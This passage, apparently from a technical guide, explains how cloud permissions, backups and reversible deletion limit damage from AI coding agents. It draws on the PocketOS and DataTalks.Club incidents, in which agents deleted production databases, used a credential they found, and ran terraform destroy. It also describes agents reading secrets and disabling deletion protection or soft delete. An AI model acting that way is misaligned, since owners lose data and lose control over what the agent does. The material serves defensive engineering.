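Credentials can also be limited in how long they last. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but in its guidance for dashboard tokens, Railway mentions no expiry and tells customers to delete the ones they want to revoke. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after Crane created it, it very probably would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

Short lifetimes work well against the misuse of forgotten credentials but do little to stop an agent from misusing its own. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that lasts an hour gives an agent ample time to do similar damage. Many apps also receive a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token stored in a file poses the same risk as any other forgotten credential.

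Customers can also reduce the number of credentials an agent can reach. Railway lets them seal a variable, so a running service receives the secret but nobody can read it in the dashboard or retrieve it through the API. The seal is permanent, and Railway does not copy sealed values into duplicated environments, which is inconvenient for developers but keeps production passwords out of test copies.

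### A separate identity for each agent

Developers often run an agent under their own login, so it inherits permissions that suited a person with judgment. AWS recommends giving each agent a role that starts with no permissions and gains only what a task requires.

Giving each agent its own role does not by itself narrow the agent's permissions. The AgentCore toolkit derived each role's name from the agent's name, so different agents had different roles, but it gave every role the same broad policy. The separate roles still made it possible to trace an action to a particular agent and to narrow one agent's role without breaking the others.

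On AgentCore, one role covers everything an agent does, and AWS says the customer cannot narrow it for a single run in the service's settings. If the tea shop's agent reads sales figures all week and deletes old staging disks on Fridays, it holds the permission to delete all week. AWS's solution is for the agent to request a temporary, narrower role for each operation. This protects the shop only if the agent's permanent role allows little besides requesting the temporary ones. Otherwise, an agent that skips the request still has the broad permissions. AWS notes that any code running alongside the agent can use the permanent role too.

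### Ceilings on permissions

AWS also lets customers set a permission boundary, a maximum that a role cannot exceed whatever its own policy allows. If *P* is the set of actions the policy allows, *C* the set the boundary allows and *D* the set that any rule denies, the role can do

(*P* ∩ *C*) − *D*

An action is allowed only if both the policy and the boundary allow it and no rule denies it. Suppose an overly broad policy lets the tea shop's agent delete disks anywhere, the boundary allows any action in staging, and a separate rule denies the deletion of backups. The agent can delete staging disks, but not production disks or backups. A boundary never grants permissions, so an agent with an empty policy can't do anything.

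Boundaries are useful because policies tend to gain permissions over time. Someone in a hurry may add a wildcard (`*`) to a policy to get a task working, but the boundary still limits what the agent can do. An administrator can set one boundary for all agents without knowing what each of them does.

When AWS published its guide in March 2026, the AgentCore CLI did not attach permissions boundaries to the roles it created. The guide's contributors had drafted a rule against creating any role without a boundary, but they relabelled it as a future recommendation after realising it would block the CLI's own deployments. Administrators who wanted boundaries on every agent had to modify the CLI or wait for AWS to change it.

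### Policies derived from use

Least privilege requires knowing which permissions a task needs, and people are bad at working this out in advance. AWS's *Deployment roles* describes a sample project whose developers wanted to replace AdministratorAccess on its deployment role with a list of the permissions the project used. They wrote the list after a thorough code review, but when they deployed the project, AWS's activity log showed 36 actions the review had missed. They needed seven rounds of deployment to get the policies right, and had to split the permissions across three policies because AWS limits each one to 6,144 characters.

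AWS's IAM Access Analyzer automates part of this by generating a policy from the actions in the activity log. The policy can omit necessary actions that didn't happen while the log was running. If the tea shop records a month of normal work, the policy will omit the commands for restoring a backup, and the owner may discover this during an emergency. The policy can also include unnecessary actions. One generated from the runs in Goel's experiment would permit the command shell, which the agent sometimes used without needing it. For agents, a person therefore still has to check whether each action in the generated policy was necessary.

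Another approach is to start with almost no permissions and add one after each refusal. AWS has a tool for this called IAM Policy Autopilot. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, demonstrated it on an agent that AWS had just blocked from writing to its memory. The tool proposed the single missing permission and displayed a prompt to apply it, with "no" as the default. The user accepted, and the agent's next run succeeded.

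Each step of this kind is small, and the resulting role can be much tighter than a ready-made one. But the method treats a refusal as a sign that the role is too narrow, even when the role has correctly stopped an agent from deleting the wrong volume. A user who has approved twenty sensible proposals may well approve the next one without reading it. If the agent can run the tool and approve its proposals itself, the role doesn't limit what the agent can do.

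### Computing permissions for each task

Researchers have tried to take this decision away from both the hurried user and the agent. *MiniScope* (2025) describes a system that works out how the existing permissions of online services relate to one another, including which broad ones contain narrower ones, and uses this to find a minimal set for the tool calls a task requires. It then prompts the user to grant that set, much as a phone does before an app can use the camera. In tests on artificial requests modelled on ten popular applications, the system added 1% to 6% to the running time and chose smaller sets of permissions than a method that left the choice to a language model.

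A system like this cannot grant less than the smallest permission a service offers. On Railway, an agent that has to delete one old volume would need admin access to the project, so the calculation would correctly return a permission that also covers the production database.

*Progent* (2025) avoids this problem by checking each tool call before it leaves the agent's software. A rule can name the tool, restrict the values passed to it, and specify what happens after a refusal. The tea shop's owner could write a rule that allows deletions only for a list of staging volumes, even though no Railway token can be limited that way. A program outside the model enforces the rules, so the model can't choose to ignore them. In three sets of tests where attackers tried to misdirect an agent, the system cut the attackers' success rate to zero and left the agents about as useful as before. The researchers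 also had language models write the rules from the user's request, with good results.

Those tests measured resistance to attackers, and an agent's honest mistakes may be harder to catch. If a model writes the rules from a vague request such as "fix the staging database", it may misjudge which volume belongs to staging, just as the agent might. Rules on tool calls also work best when each tool does one thing. An agent with a command shell can send any request as a line of text, and a rule would have to recognise a deletion inside that text. The platform receives the same request in a fixed format that specifies the operation and the volume's identifier, so it can check the request far more reliably than a filter on the agent's side can.

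## Why do backups disappear together with the data they copy?

Backups can disappear with the original data for two reasons, which people often confuse. The copy may share storage with the original, so whatever destroys that storage destroys both. Or the copy may be on other machines, but the platform deletes it with the original because the platform's records list it as part of the original. Moving a copy to other hardware prevents only the first kind of loss.

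### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

A disk holds data in numbered blocks, and the file system keeps a list of the blocks that make up the current data. A full backup has to read and rewrite every block. A copy-on-write snapshot saves only the list. From then on, the system leaves the listed blocks alone and writes any changes to unused blocks. (Some systems instead copy the old contents elsewhere before overwriting a block, which has the same effect.)

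Suppose the tea shop's data fills six blocks and the owner takes a snapshot on Monday. On Tuesday an agent changes the delivery addresses stored in block 3, and the system writes the new version to block 7. On Wednesday new orders change the data in block 6, and the system writes the new version to block 8.

| | Live volume | Monday's snapshot | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
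| Tuesday | 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |
| Wednesday | 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8 |

A full copy would have brought the total to 12 blocks on Monday. The snapshot took almost no space at first and has since grown to two blocks, one for each change. Taking a snapshot is also nearly instant, however large the volume. If 1 GB of existing data changes each day on a 100 GB volume, the volume and six daily snapshots need about 106 GB, compared with 700 GB for the volume and six full copies.

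If the agent got the addresses wrong, the owner can use Monday's list to recover block 3. This works even if the agent deletes every file, because deleting files only removes blocks from the live list. But blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 exist only once, so if the disk fails, the live volume and the snapshot both lose them. Taking more snapshots would not prevent this.

When a storage system deletes a volume, it could discard the live list and keep every block that a snapshot still needs, so shared blocks alone don't force it to delete the snapshots too. ZFS, the file system that Railway uses, treats snapshots as part of the file system they record. It won't destroy a file system that has snapshots unless the command covers them too. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway runs *zfs destroy -r* when a volume's waiting period ends. The *-r* extends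 the command to the snapshots, so they are deleted with the volume.

### Railway's volume backups

Railway describes its volume backups as incremental and copy-on-write, and charges only for data not already in the volume or another backup. This is consistent with ZFS snapshots on the volume's own storage, though Railway has not confirmed where it stores them. In the questions and answers that accompanied the launch, Railway's *Volume Backups* said that the feature doesn't help a customer who deletes the volume, service or project.

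These backups are opt-in, so until the customer picks a schedule or makes a backup by hand, even a bad edit can be permanent. The thread *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026) describes a customer who ran a database tool in August after entering the production database where the tool expected a scratch copy. The customer found no obvious restore point, and Railway replied automatically that its databases are "unmanaged", so it had no automatic snapshots to restore. A daily backup would have protected well against this accident because the disk itself was undamaged.

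Customers can also lose their backups by choosing the wrong one of two similar commands. Deleting a volume removes the disk from the project, and the customer has 48 hours to undo it. Wiping a volume empties the disk but leaves it in place, which is useful for restarting a broken database from scratch, for example. Wiping is more dangerous, although it sounds milder. It has no waiting period, as muckenhammer-create found, and it deletes all the volume's backups, according to Railway's documentation.

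Wiping a Railway volume also destroys its copy-on-write snapshots, which would survive if every file were deleted in the ordinary way. Railway therefore probably wipes a volume by destroying its file system and creating an empty one. If so, a different method of wiping would leave the backups intact.

After the PocketOS deletion, a worried customer started the thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* (document8n), and a reply on Railway's behalf promised "decoupling backups from volumes so a deletion can't take them with it". But Railway's later guide for Postgres users still lists exported dumps as the only copies that survive the deletion of a volume or project. It makes no exception for Railway's continuous archiving, even though that writes to a separate storage bucket instead of the volume. Either Railway has not finished the work or it has not updated the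 guide.

The guide describes its offsite dump as a copy that "survives anything happening to the project", but its instructions are to create a bucket in that same project and upload the dump there. It also mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative. The reply to document8n warned against keeping the backup in the project, because a bucket there is "not a real backup" if the whole project is lost. document8n complained, fairly, about having to set up and monitor a second provider just to back up the first, but a customer who wants a copy that outlives the project has little choice.

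Restoring a backup can put newer ones at risk. According to Railway's page on backups, a restore creates a new volume with copies of the restored backup and all older ones, while newer backups stay on the old, detached volume. A customer who restores Tuesday's backup on Friday and then deletes the old volume would presumably lose the backups from Wednesday and Thursday. But according to the Postgres guide, the restore itself removes the newer backups. Until Railway reconciles these accounts, customers should export anything they may need from the newer backups before restoring an older one.

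### When the copy is elsewhere and still goes

According to AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance*, Amazon RDS, a managed database service, backs up databases automatically by default and stores the backups in S3, a separate file storage service. A customer can restore the database to any second within the retention period. Neither a failed database disk nor a bad edit affects these backups. But if someone deletes the database, AWS also deletes its automated backups by default.

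This is a cascading deletion, like the one that hid PocketOS's backups. A cloud platform keeps a record of every resource in its own database, and a backup's record points to the record of the database it came from. Deleting the customer's database would leave that pointer leading nowhere, so the platform's designers have to choose whether to refuse the deletion while backups exist, keep the backups without the link, or delete them as well. AWS does not disclose how its records work internally, but the result for the customer is the same as if it had chosen the third option.

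Cascading deletion is often sensible. When the tea shop deletes an abandoned shopping basket, it should also delete the list of items in it, because nobody has any use for the list. But the shop may need invoices long after a customer has closed an account. Customers likewise need backups most when the original is gone, so deleting both together defeats much of the purpose of having backups.

There are reasonable arguments for deleting backups along with the database. The customer may want the data gone for good, perhaps for privacy reasons, and may not want to keep paying to store copies. But the platform receives the same command when an agent has picked the wrong database.

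### What Amazon RDS does by default

AWS's documentation appears inconsistent about what happens to automated backups when a customer deletes an RDS database. The API reference page, *DeleteDBInstance*, lists an optional parameter, *DeleteAutomatedBackups*, which by default removes the backups immediately. But according to the help page *How do I delete Amazon RDS resources?*, RDS keeps the backups for the retention period the customer configured.

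The API reference is the authority here, because it defines what AWS does when a request omits the parameter. AWS had not changed this default as of September 2026. The help page is for customers who want to stop paying for leftover resources, and its statement is true for those who chose to keep their backups. Customers have had that choice since November 2018, when AWS announced it in *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*.

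AWS makes the caller decide about the final snapshot, a last copy made just before the deletion. A delete request fails unless it names a final snapshot or explicitly skips it. But the caller can lose the automated backups without knowing that the *DeleteAutomatedBackups* parameter exists. The example request in the AWS reference skips the final snapshot and leaves out this parameter. A developer or agent who sent that request with the name of a real database would destroy the data and all its automated backups in the same region.

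Two kinds of copy would survive even that request if they already existed. AWS never deletes manual snapshots along with the database, and it keeps automated backups that the customer has replicated to another region.

Automated backups that a customer keeps after deleting a database may not last long. They expire on the schedule that applied before the deletion, and AWS makes no new ones, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. AWS's *Backup retention period* lists a default of seven days for a database created in the console and one day for a database created through the API or command line. If an agent deleted an API-created database on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday, the retained backups would probably be gone. A final snapshot does not expire, and AWS strongly recommends taking one even when keeping the automated backups.

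### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. At about 11 p.m. the agent deleted the production database of the course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, tells the story candidly, and he added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

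The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file, and the command *terraform destroy* deletes every resource listed there.

Claude Code advised Grigorev to set up the new site as a separate Terraform project. He instead added the site to the course platform's project so the two could share a private network, which he estimated would save $5 to $10 a month. The platform's development and production versions already shared one state file, so nothing in Terraform separated them from each other or from the new site.

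Grigorev had also just moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of any existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already creating them while he was still wondering why there were so many. He stopped it partway and asked it to delete only the duplicates. In the interview he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first.

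While the agent was deleting duplicates, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one for production, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed running *terraform destroy* as cleaner and simpler than removing resources one by one, and he let it. Because the state file was now the one for production, the command removed the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

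*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file by itself produced only duplicates, which cost a little money. Losing the database also required the shared project, the swapped state file and Grigorev's consent to the last command. Grigorev accepts the blame and says he relied too heavily on the agent.

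At first he was not worried, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The event log in the console listed that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. AWS support later told him that the request had been to delete everything.

Grigorev probably never wrote that instruction, because Terraform deletes automated backups of RDS databases by default. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer called this "surprising default behavior" and proposed reversing it in GitLab's deployment tool, so that customers would not discover the problem when they most needed a backup. The request must also have skipped the final snapshot, since AWS would otherwise have made one. Deletion protection was evidently off too, because Grigorev turned it on only afterwards.

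To get a quick answer, he upgraded to a paid support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied within about 40 minutes and confirmed that AWS still had a snapshot that his console did not show. Releasing it to his account took much longer, until about 24 hours after the deletion. He recreated the database from the snapshot, and the table that stored course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

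The recovery contradicts the API reference, where AWS states that deleted automated backups "can't be recovered". It agrees better with the user guide, where AWS tells customers to contact support at once because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. As at PocketOS, the business depended on a copy that the owner could not see or restore, and nobody had promised him that it existed.

Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. But if the hidden copy was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database, and any homework students submitted that day would have been missing.

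Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also exports a backup to S3 every night, outside Terraform's control, with versioning on so that earlier versions of a deleted file remain. Another nightly job creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. The job then stops this copy and deletes the previous night's. This way he finds out within a day if his backups stop working, and always has a recent copy ready to start.

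These copies would have survived the February mistake, because *terraform destroy* deletes only what is in the state file. But they are not fully independent, because Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account to avoid extra work. An agent with broad credentials for that account could delete the database, the nightly copy and the exported files. In the interview he acknowledges that he would use separate accounts if he had a team, and that the agent should not have access to production.

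### How other providers treat backups after a deletion

AWS applies the same default to clusters on Aurora, its other relational database service. When a customer deletes a cluster, AWS immediately removes its automated backups unless the customer's AWS Backup policy includes a rule for point-in-time restores, according to AWS's *deleteAutomatedBackups*. Alibaba Cloud instead keeps the latest backup of a deleted MySQL database by default, according to its *Backup retention policy for released instances*. ScyllaDB, which runs its own database as a cloud service, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster but now keeps them for a day. The Russian provider Cloud.ru deletes automated backups and keeps manual ones, according to its *Will Backups Be Retained After My RDS DB Instance Is Deleted?*

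| Service | Automatic backups by default | Do they survive deletion by default? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS | On, kept for 1 day (API) or 7 days (console) | No | Removed immediately |
| Railway volumes | Off | Only while the deletion can be undone | 48 hours, or not at all after a wipe |
| Alibaba Cloud RDS for MySQL | Unconfirmed | The latest one does | Free for 7 days, then at a charge |
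| ScyllaDB Cloud | Nightly | Yes | 1 day, or up to 60 if the customer chooses |
| Cloud.ru RDS | Unconfirmed | No | Removed with the database |

The table lists services called "RDS" from three companies, and their defaults differ. Alibaba Cloud keeps a backup of a deleted database by default, but only for databases on cloud disks that customers bought on or after 1 February 2024. An agent or engineer used to that default would be wrong to expect the same from Amazon.

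A backup that survives a deletion may still contain corrupted data or expire before anyone notices the deletion. Alibaba Cloud keeps a single backup by default, which is enough if an agent deletes a healthy database but not if the agent had already corrupted the data. ScyllaDB keeps a deleted cluster's nightly backups, but by default the customer has only a day to notice the deletion.

Plain disks vary just as much. NetApp's storage systems keep a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Deleting a volume on Akamai's cloud cannot be undone, according to the company's *Delete a volume*. Replit's agent wiped a customer's live data in 2025. Replit customers must turn on scheduled daily backups of a production database by choosing how long to keep them (Replit, 2026).

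Providers change these defaults and sometimes describe them inconsistently, so the safest way to learn one is to test it. A customer can create a throwaway database with the same tool that created the real one, wait for a backup, delete the database through the API as an agent would, and check whether the backup still exists.

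## How can a platform make deletion reversible?

A platform can make deletion reversible by delaying the erasure or by keeping a copy that the deletion doesn't affect. An agent might use any permission its credential carries, so the most useful question about a safeguard is whether the credential that can delete the data can also remove the safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Can the deleting credential remove it? |
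|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Immediate erasure | Depends on the service |
| Deletion protection | A delete request sent on its own | Yes, if it can change the database's settings |
| Final snapshot | Loss of data newer than the last backup | Yes, usually by skipping it |
| Backup in a separate account | Loss of every copy at once | No, unless it also works in that account |
| Backup locked for a fixed term | Early deletion of the copy | Not if the lock is permanent |
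| Approval by a second identity | The operations that need approval | No, unless the requester can also approve |

### Soft delete

Google's file storage service, Cloud Storage, has soft delete on by default, which keeps deleted files recoverable for seven days. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. Soft delete also keeps the old version of a file when a program overwrites it, which helps when an agent replaces good data with bad. Nobody can alter or permanently erase the retained files during this period.

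A program with permission to change a bucket's settings can turn soft delete off, as the permissions listed in Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* show. The change applies only to later deletions. If an agent deletes the tea shop's invoices and then turns soft delete off, the owner can still restore them for seven days, but if it turns soft delete off first, the deletion is permanent. An agent told to cut the storage bill might well turn it off first, because soft-deleted files still cost money. Soft delete also doesn't help if the agent deletes the whole Google Cloud project that contains the bucket.

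Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, splits deletion into two operations. The first hides the item, for 90 days by default, and the second, called purging, erases it. Purging needs a separate permission, so an owner can let an agent delete keys without letting it purge them. Microsoft also offers purge protection, which blocks purging until the waiting period ends. It is off by default, but once a customer turns it on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it.

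Older API versions can let programs get around soft delete. Azure Backup, Microsoft's backup service, keeps deleted backups for 14 days at no charge, and its website no longer lets customers turn this off. But in most regions this enforcement is still in preview, and programs there that use older API versions can disable soft delete and then delete backups immediately. Railway's old API command had a similar gap. An agent may use an older version because that's the one installed on its machine.

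The waiting period also needs to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Suppose an agent deletes the tea shop's archive of invoices on Friday at 16:00 and the platform allows 48 hours to undo it. The waiting period ends on Sunday at 16:00, 17 hours before the team returns on Monday at 9:00. The team would have needed at least 65 hours, or 89 if Monday were a public holiday. If the agent had deleted the archive on Saturday at noon instead, the team would have had until noon on Monday to restore it.

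People usually notice a missing production database sooner than a missing archive because customers complain. An archive is at greater risk because nobody may open it until the end of the month. An email alert helps only if someone reads it over the weekend.

### Deletion protection and final snapshots

Deletion protection works well against deletions that nobody intended. A Hacker News commenter, easton, gives the example of Terraform, which may replace a database to apply a change to its description. With protection on, AWS refuses the deletion, and the engineer learns from the error that Terraform was about to delete the database.

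Deletion protection is much weaker against an agent that can also modify the database, because the agent can turn the protection off after a refusal and repeat the request. This takes two more commands, but no further permission and no one else's approval. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS after losing the DataTalks.Club database. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he concedes that anyone can still remove it from the command line, but he values the "friction" it adds.

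Withholding the permission to modify the database is awkward when an agent has to adjust its settings, because AWS uses the same command to change those settings and to turn off deletion protection. Deletion protection also covers only the database as a whole, so an agent that can log in may still be able to empty every table.

A final snapshot, taken when a database is deleted, saves data written since the last nightly backup, such as new orders. But the caller can skip it, and a credential that can delete snapshots can remove it afterwards. AWS can also take a final snapshot only if the database is in its normal "available" state, and an agent might try to delete and rebuild a database because it isn't in that state.

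### Backups that the agent's credential can't delete

The owner of the tea shop could copy each night's backup to a second cloud account that the agent cannot access. The copies would then survive even if the agent deleted everything in the main account. But if the main account holds a credential for writing to the second one, an agent that finds it might overwrite old backups. It is safer for the second account to fetch the copies itself, or to accept new files but block changes to existing ones.

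AWS sells a version of this called a logically air-gapped vault, which stores the copies in accounts that AWS owns, separate from the customer's systems. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, each vault has a permanent lock and keeps backups for at least seven days. Customers can share the vault with another of their accounts and restore from there. AWS (2025) added "multi-party approval", which lets several people jointly authorise access to the backups if the owning account becomes unavailable. This approval applies to recovering backups, not to deleting them.

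A simpler option is to keep the backups in the same account and give the agent a role that can't delete them. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* recommends the Backup Operator role for automated programs. This role can run backups and restores but can't delete backup data. The restriction works only as long as the agent doesn't find a credential with more permissions.

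AWS offers two kinds of lock for ordinary backup vaults, both meant to prevent backups from being deleted early. Anyone with sufficient permissions can remove a lock in governance mode. A lock in compliance mode has a grace period of at least 72 hours, after which neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock or delete a backup before its retention period ends. An API request that omits the grace period creates a governance lock, so a developer who uses the default gets the weaker kind.

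Google offers a similar lock for backups of its NetApp volumes, with terms from 2 to 5,475 days that customers can lengthen but not shorten. Google Cloud's *About backups* contradicts itself on whether the lock covers backups that already exist when the customer sets it. According to one passage it does, but according to another, anyone with the right permissions can delete them. It is safer to assume that these older backups are unprotected.

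An agent can also make a locked backup useless without deleting it. Many customers encrypt their backups with a key they manage themselves, and Google warns that losing access to the key can make the data unrecoverable. If the agent's credential can destroy the key, the backup isn't independent, however long the lock lasts. This is a good reason to turn on purge protection for encryption keys. Closing an AWS account can also destroy a locked backup, because AWS deletes the vault's contents 90 days after the closure unless the customer reopens the account.

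Locking existing backups doesn't ensure that new ones are made. If an agent turned off the nightly backup schedule in March, the newest protected copy in June would still be from March.

### The dispute over confirmation

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane demanded in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that platforms make destructive operations require confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". Crane suggested typing the volume's name or giving approval by text message, email or some other means outside the API.

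Requiring someone to type a volume's name to confirm a deletion fails Crane's own test, because an agent that can look up a volume can also type its name. Confirmation by email or text message is better, but only if the agent can't read the messages. An agent that manages its owner's inbox could click the confirmation link itself.

Many programmers on Hacker News thought the demand was based on a misunderstanding of what an API is for. "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?" asked ad_hockey, who argued that the check belongs in the client, the program that sends the request. An account named jeremyccrane, apparently Crane's, replied elsewhere in the thread that all destructive actions should require human intervention. Someone1234 objected that there would then be no point in having destructive commands in the API, because nobody could automate them. A company whose test system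 creates and deletes 50 databases a day would need 50 approvals a day, and whoever gave them would soon stop reading the requests.

Prisma, which makes software for managing databases, builds safeguards into its client tool. Version 8 has no command for deleting or resetting a database. When a program runs the tool with nobody present to answer questions, it blocks changes that would destroy data and returns an error. These safeguards should prevent many accidents, but only for agents that use the tool. PocketOS's agent wrote its own request to Railway's API, so a check in Railway's command-line tool would not have stopped it. On this point, Crane was right to want the safeguard on the platform's side.

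Some commenters proposed two-step deletion in the API. falcor84 had built APIs in which the first request changes nothing and returns a list of what the deletion would remove, along with a random token. The caller must send the token back to carry out the deletion. The token is valid only for that deletion, and if the resources change in the meantime, the caller has to start again.

whartung's objection was that an agent would look up the second step and perform it, so the problem was "a privilege issue, not an execution issue". That's true of an agent set on deleting the volume. But PocketOS's agent was apparently mistaken about what it was deleting, and a reply that listed a production volume and its backups might have corrected it. Warnings of that kind helped some models far more than others in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. A two-step deletion that the same credential can complete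 would therefore probably prevent some accidents, but an owner can't count on it.

Two-step deletion is much safer when the second step needs another identity. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a feature like this in Azure Backup. The customer chooses which sensitive operations need approval, such as deleting backups or shortening how long Azure keeps them. Disabling soft delete and removing the approval requirement itself always need approval. A second administrator approves a request by temporarily granting the first a special role, and Azure blocks the operation without that role. The safeguard fails if the first administrator can also grant the role.

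Microsoft allows one person to fill both positions in a small organisation, provided they use separate accounts. The tea shop's owner could therefore give the agent one account and keep the other on a phone. But the approval covers a period of time, not a single command. If the owner approves an hour for removing one old backup, an agent with the first account could use that hour to delete others. falcor84's token is safer in this respect. Azure also requires approval only for the backups, so the agent can still delete the live database without asking anyone.

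Delayed erasure avoids most of the dispute. Another commenter, lelanthran, described an API that disconnects the data immediately and erases it 24 hours later. An unattended script can continue without waiting, so the API still works as Abdelwahab says Railway's customers expect, and a person has time to undo a mistake. Only erasing data before the delay ends then needs approval, and those requests should be rare enough for a person to read each one properly. Key Vault comes close to this design if the owner doesn't give the agent permission to purge.

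### What reversibility costs

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, multiply the length of the waiting period by the amount of data the customer deletes and the price of storage. Suppose the tea shop stores 1,000 GB of files, deletes 100 GB a month and pays $0.02 per GB per month, the price in their example. A month has 30.4375 days on average, so with a seven-day window the shop pays an extra

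(7 ÷ 30.4375) × 100 GB × $0.02 = $0.46 a month

| Window | Deleted data kept, on average | Extra cost per month | Increase in the storage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6.6 GB | $0.13 | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 23.0 GB | $0.46 | 2.3% |
| 30 days | 98.6 GB | $1.97 | 9.9% |

For a shop like this, the longer window is clearly worth the money. The case is weaker for a company that processes video and deletes its temporary files after an hour. Instead of paying to store each file for one hour, it pays for 169 hours with a seven-day window or 721 with a 30-day window. Noer and Roth recommend turning soft delete off for data that the customer can easily regenerate.

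Some companies have turned soft delete off more widely. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled it on the Google storage it uses for backups because its customers would have had to pay for it. Instaclustr said it already keeps backups for seven days, including after a customer deletes a cluster. That protects against a customer's mistake, but soft delete would also have protected against Instaclustr deleting the backup files by mistake.

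Delays and locks can also break automation. A Key Vault's name stays reserved until the waiting period ends, so a test script that deletes a vault and recreates it under the same name may fail for up to 90 days. With Google's NetApp backups, a customer might set a schedule to keep 14 daily backups but lock each one for 30 days. The scheduler then can't delete the oldest backup after 14 days. A volume can have at most 1,000 backups, and if locked ones fill that quota, Google can't make any new ones.

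Mistakes with permanent locks are also irreversible. One customer asked on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, how to delete a backup they had accidentally locked with its retention set to "forever". The answer was that nobody can delete it after the grace period. An agent that can set locks could make the same mistake and leave its owner with a permanent bill, so permission to lock backups needs as much care as permission to delete them.

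Reversible deletion may conflict with the right of people in the EU to have organisations erase their personal data. People exercise this right more often than most other data protection rights, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. On Hacker News, dpark asked whether a company could answer an erasure request by saying that its database provider refused to delete the data.

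Regulators differ on whether deleted data may remain in backups. The UK's regulator, the ICO, accepts that it may stay there until the organisation overwrites it on schedule, as long as the organisation puts the data "beyond use" and tells the person what will happen to it. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* reports that Poland's regulator took a stricter position in November 2025, requiring organisations to delete the data from backups too and to choose backup systems that allow this.

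Nobody can delete one person's data from a backup under a compliance lock. But EU law generally gives organisations a month to act on a request, so if every backup expires after three weeks, the last copy of the data will be gone in time. A company whose lock lasts several years could hardly satisfy the Polish regulator. Even under the British approach, restoring an old backup brings back data the company had erased, so the company has to keep a list of erasures and repeat them after each restore.

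### Why restoring needs testing

An undo may restore less than the agent deleted. When a customer restores a Google storage bucket from the command line, the bucket comes back empty, and the customer has to restore the files separately. Recovering a deleted key vault doesn't bring back the permissions that people and programs had on it. Either limitation could add hours to an outage if the owner only discovers it during an emergency.

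Grigorev admits he had never fully tested a restore before the DataTalks.Club deletion. He now runs a nightly test that restores the latest automated backup and counts the rows in one table. The test then stops the restored database, so he pays for storage but not for computing. He also gets a realistic estimate from the test of how long part of a recovery would take.

Counting rows shows that the database starts and answers queries, but not that the data is right. If an agent overwrote every student's homework with the same text, the count would not change. A better check would also compare the newest entries and a sample of older ones with known values.

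The nightly test would not have exposed the fault that left Grigorev without his database, either. His automated backups may have worked until the deletion removed them, so a test the night before could have passed. To find the fault, he would have had to delete a test database and try to recover it. He also doesn't mention testing the files he exports to S3, which he would need if both the database and its automated backups were gone.

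## What separates a newly installed agent from the systems around it?

A cloud platform can check only the requests that reach it. The defaults on the machine where an agent runs, often a developer's laptop, determine which files the agent can read, which credentials it can find and which commands it can run without anyone checking them.

### What an agent inherits from its user

When the tea shop's owner starts a coding agent in a terminal, the operating system runs it under the owner's account. Desktop operating systems mostly control access to files by account, not by program, so the agent can open almost any file the owner can. That includes the shop's tax records, the keys for logging in to its servers, and the file where the AWS command-line tool keeps its credentials. The agent also receives a copy of the terminal's environment variables, named values that developers often use to pass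 passwords to programs.

The owner never decided to give the agent any of this access. A text editor started in the same terminal has the same ambient authority, but it doesn't search for a key when it gets an error message. Phones are stricter, since an app can't read the contacts until the user agrees.

In the experiment with GPT-5.1, Goel also ran a scenario with secrets in the environment variables, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. The result shows that nothing in a basic setup prevents this, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work, because Goel designed the scenario to expose the problem.

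### From written instructions to virtual machines

Users and vendors can put several barriers around an agent. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model itself | The model misjudges or ignores them |
| Approval prompts | The user | The user approves without reading |
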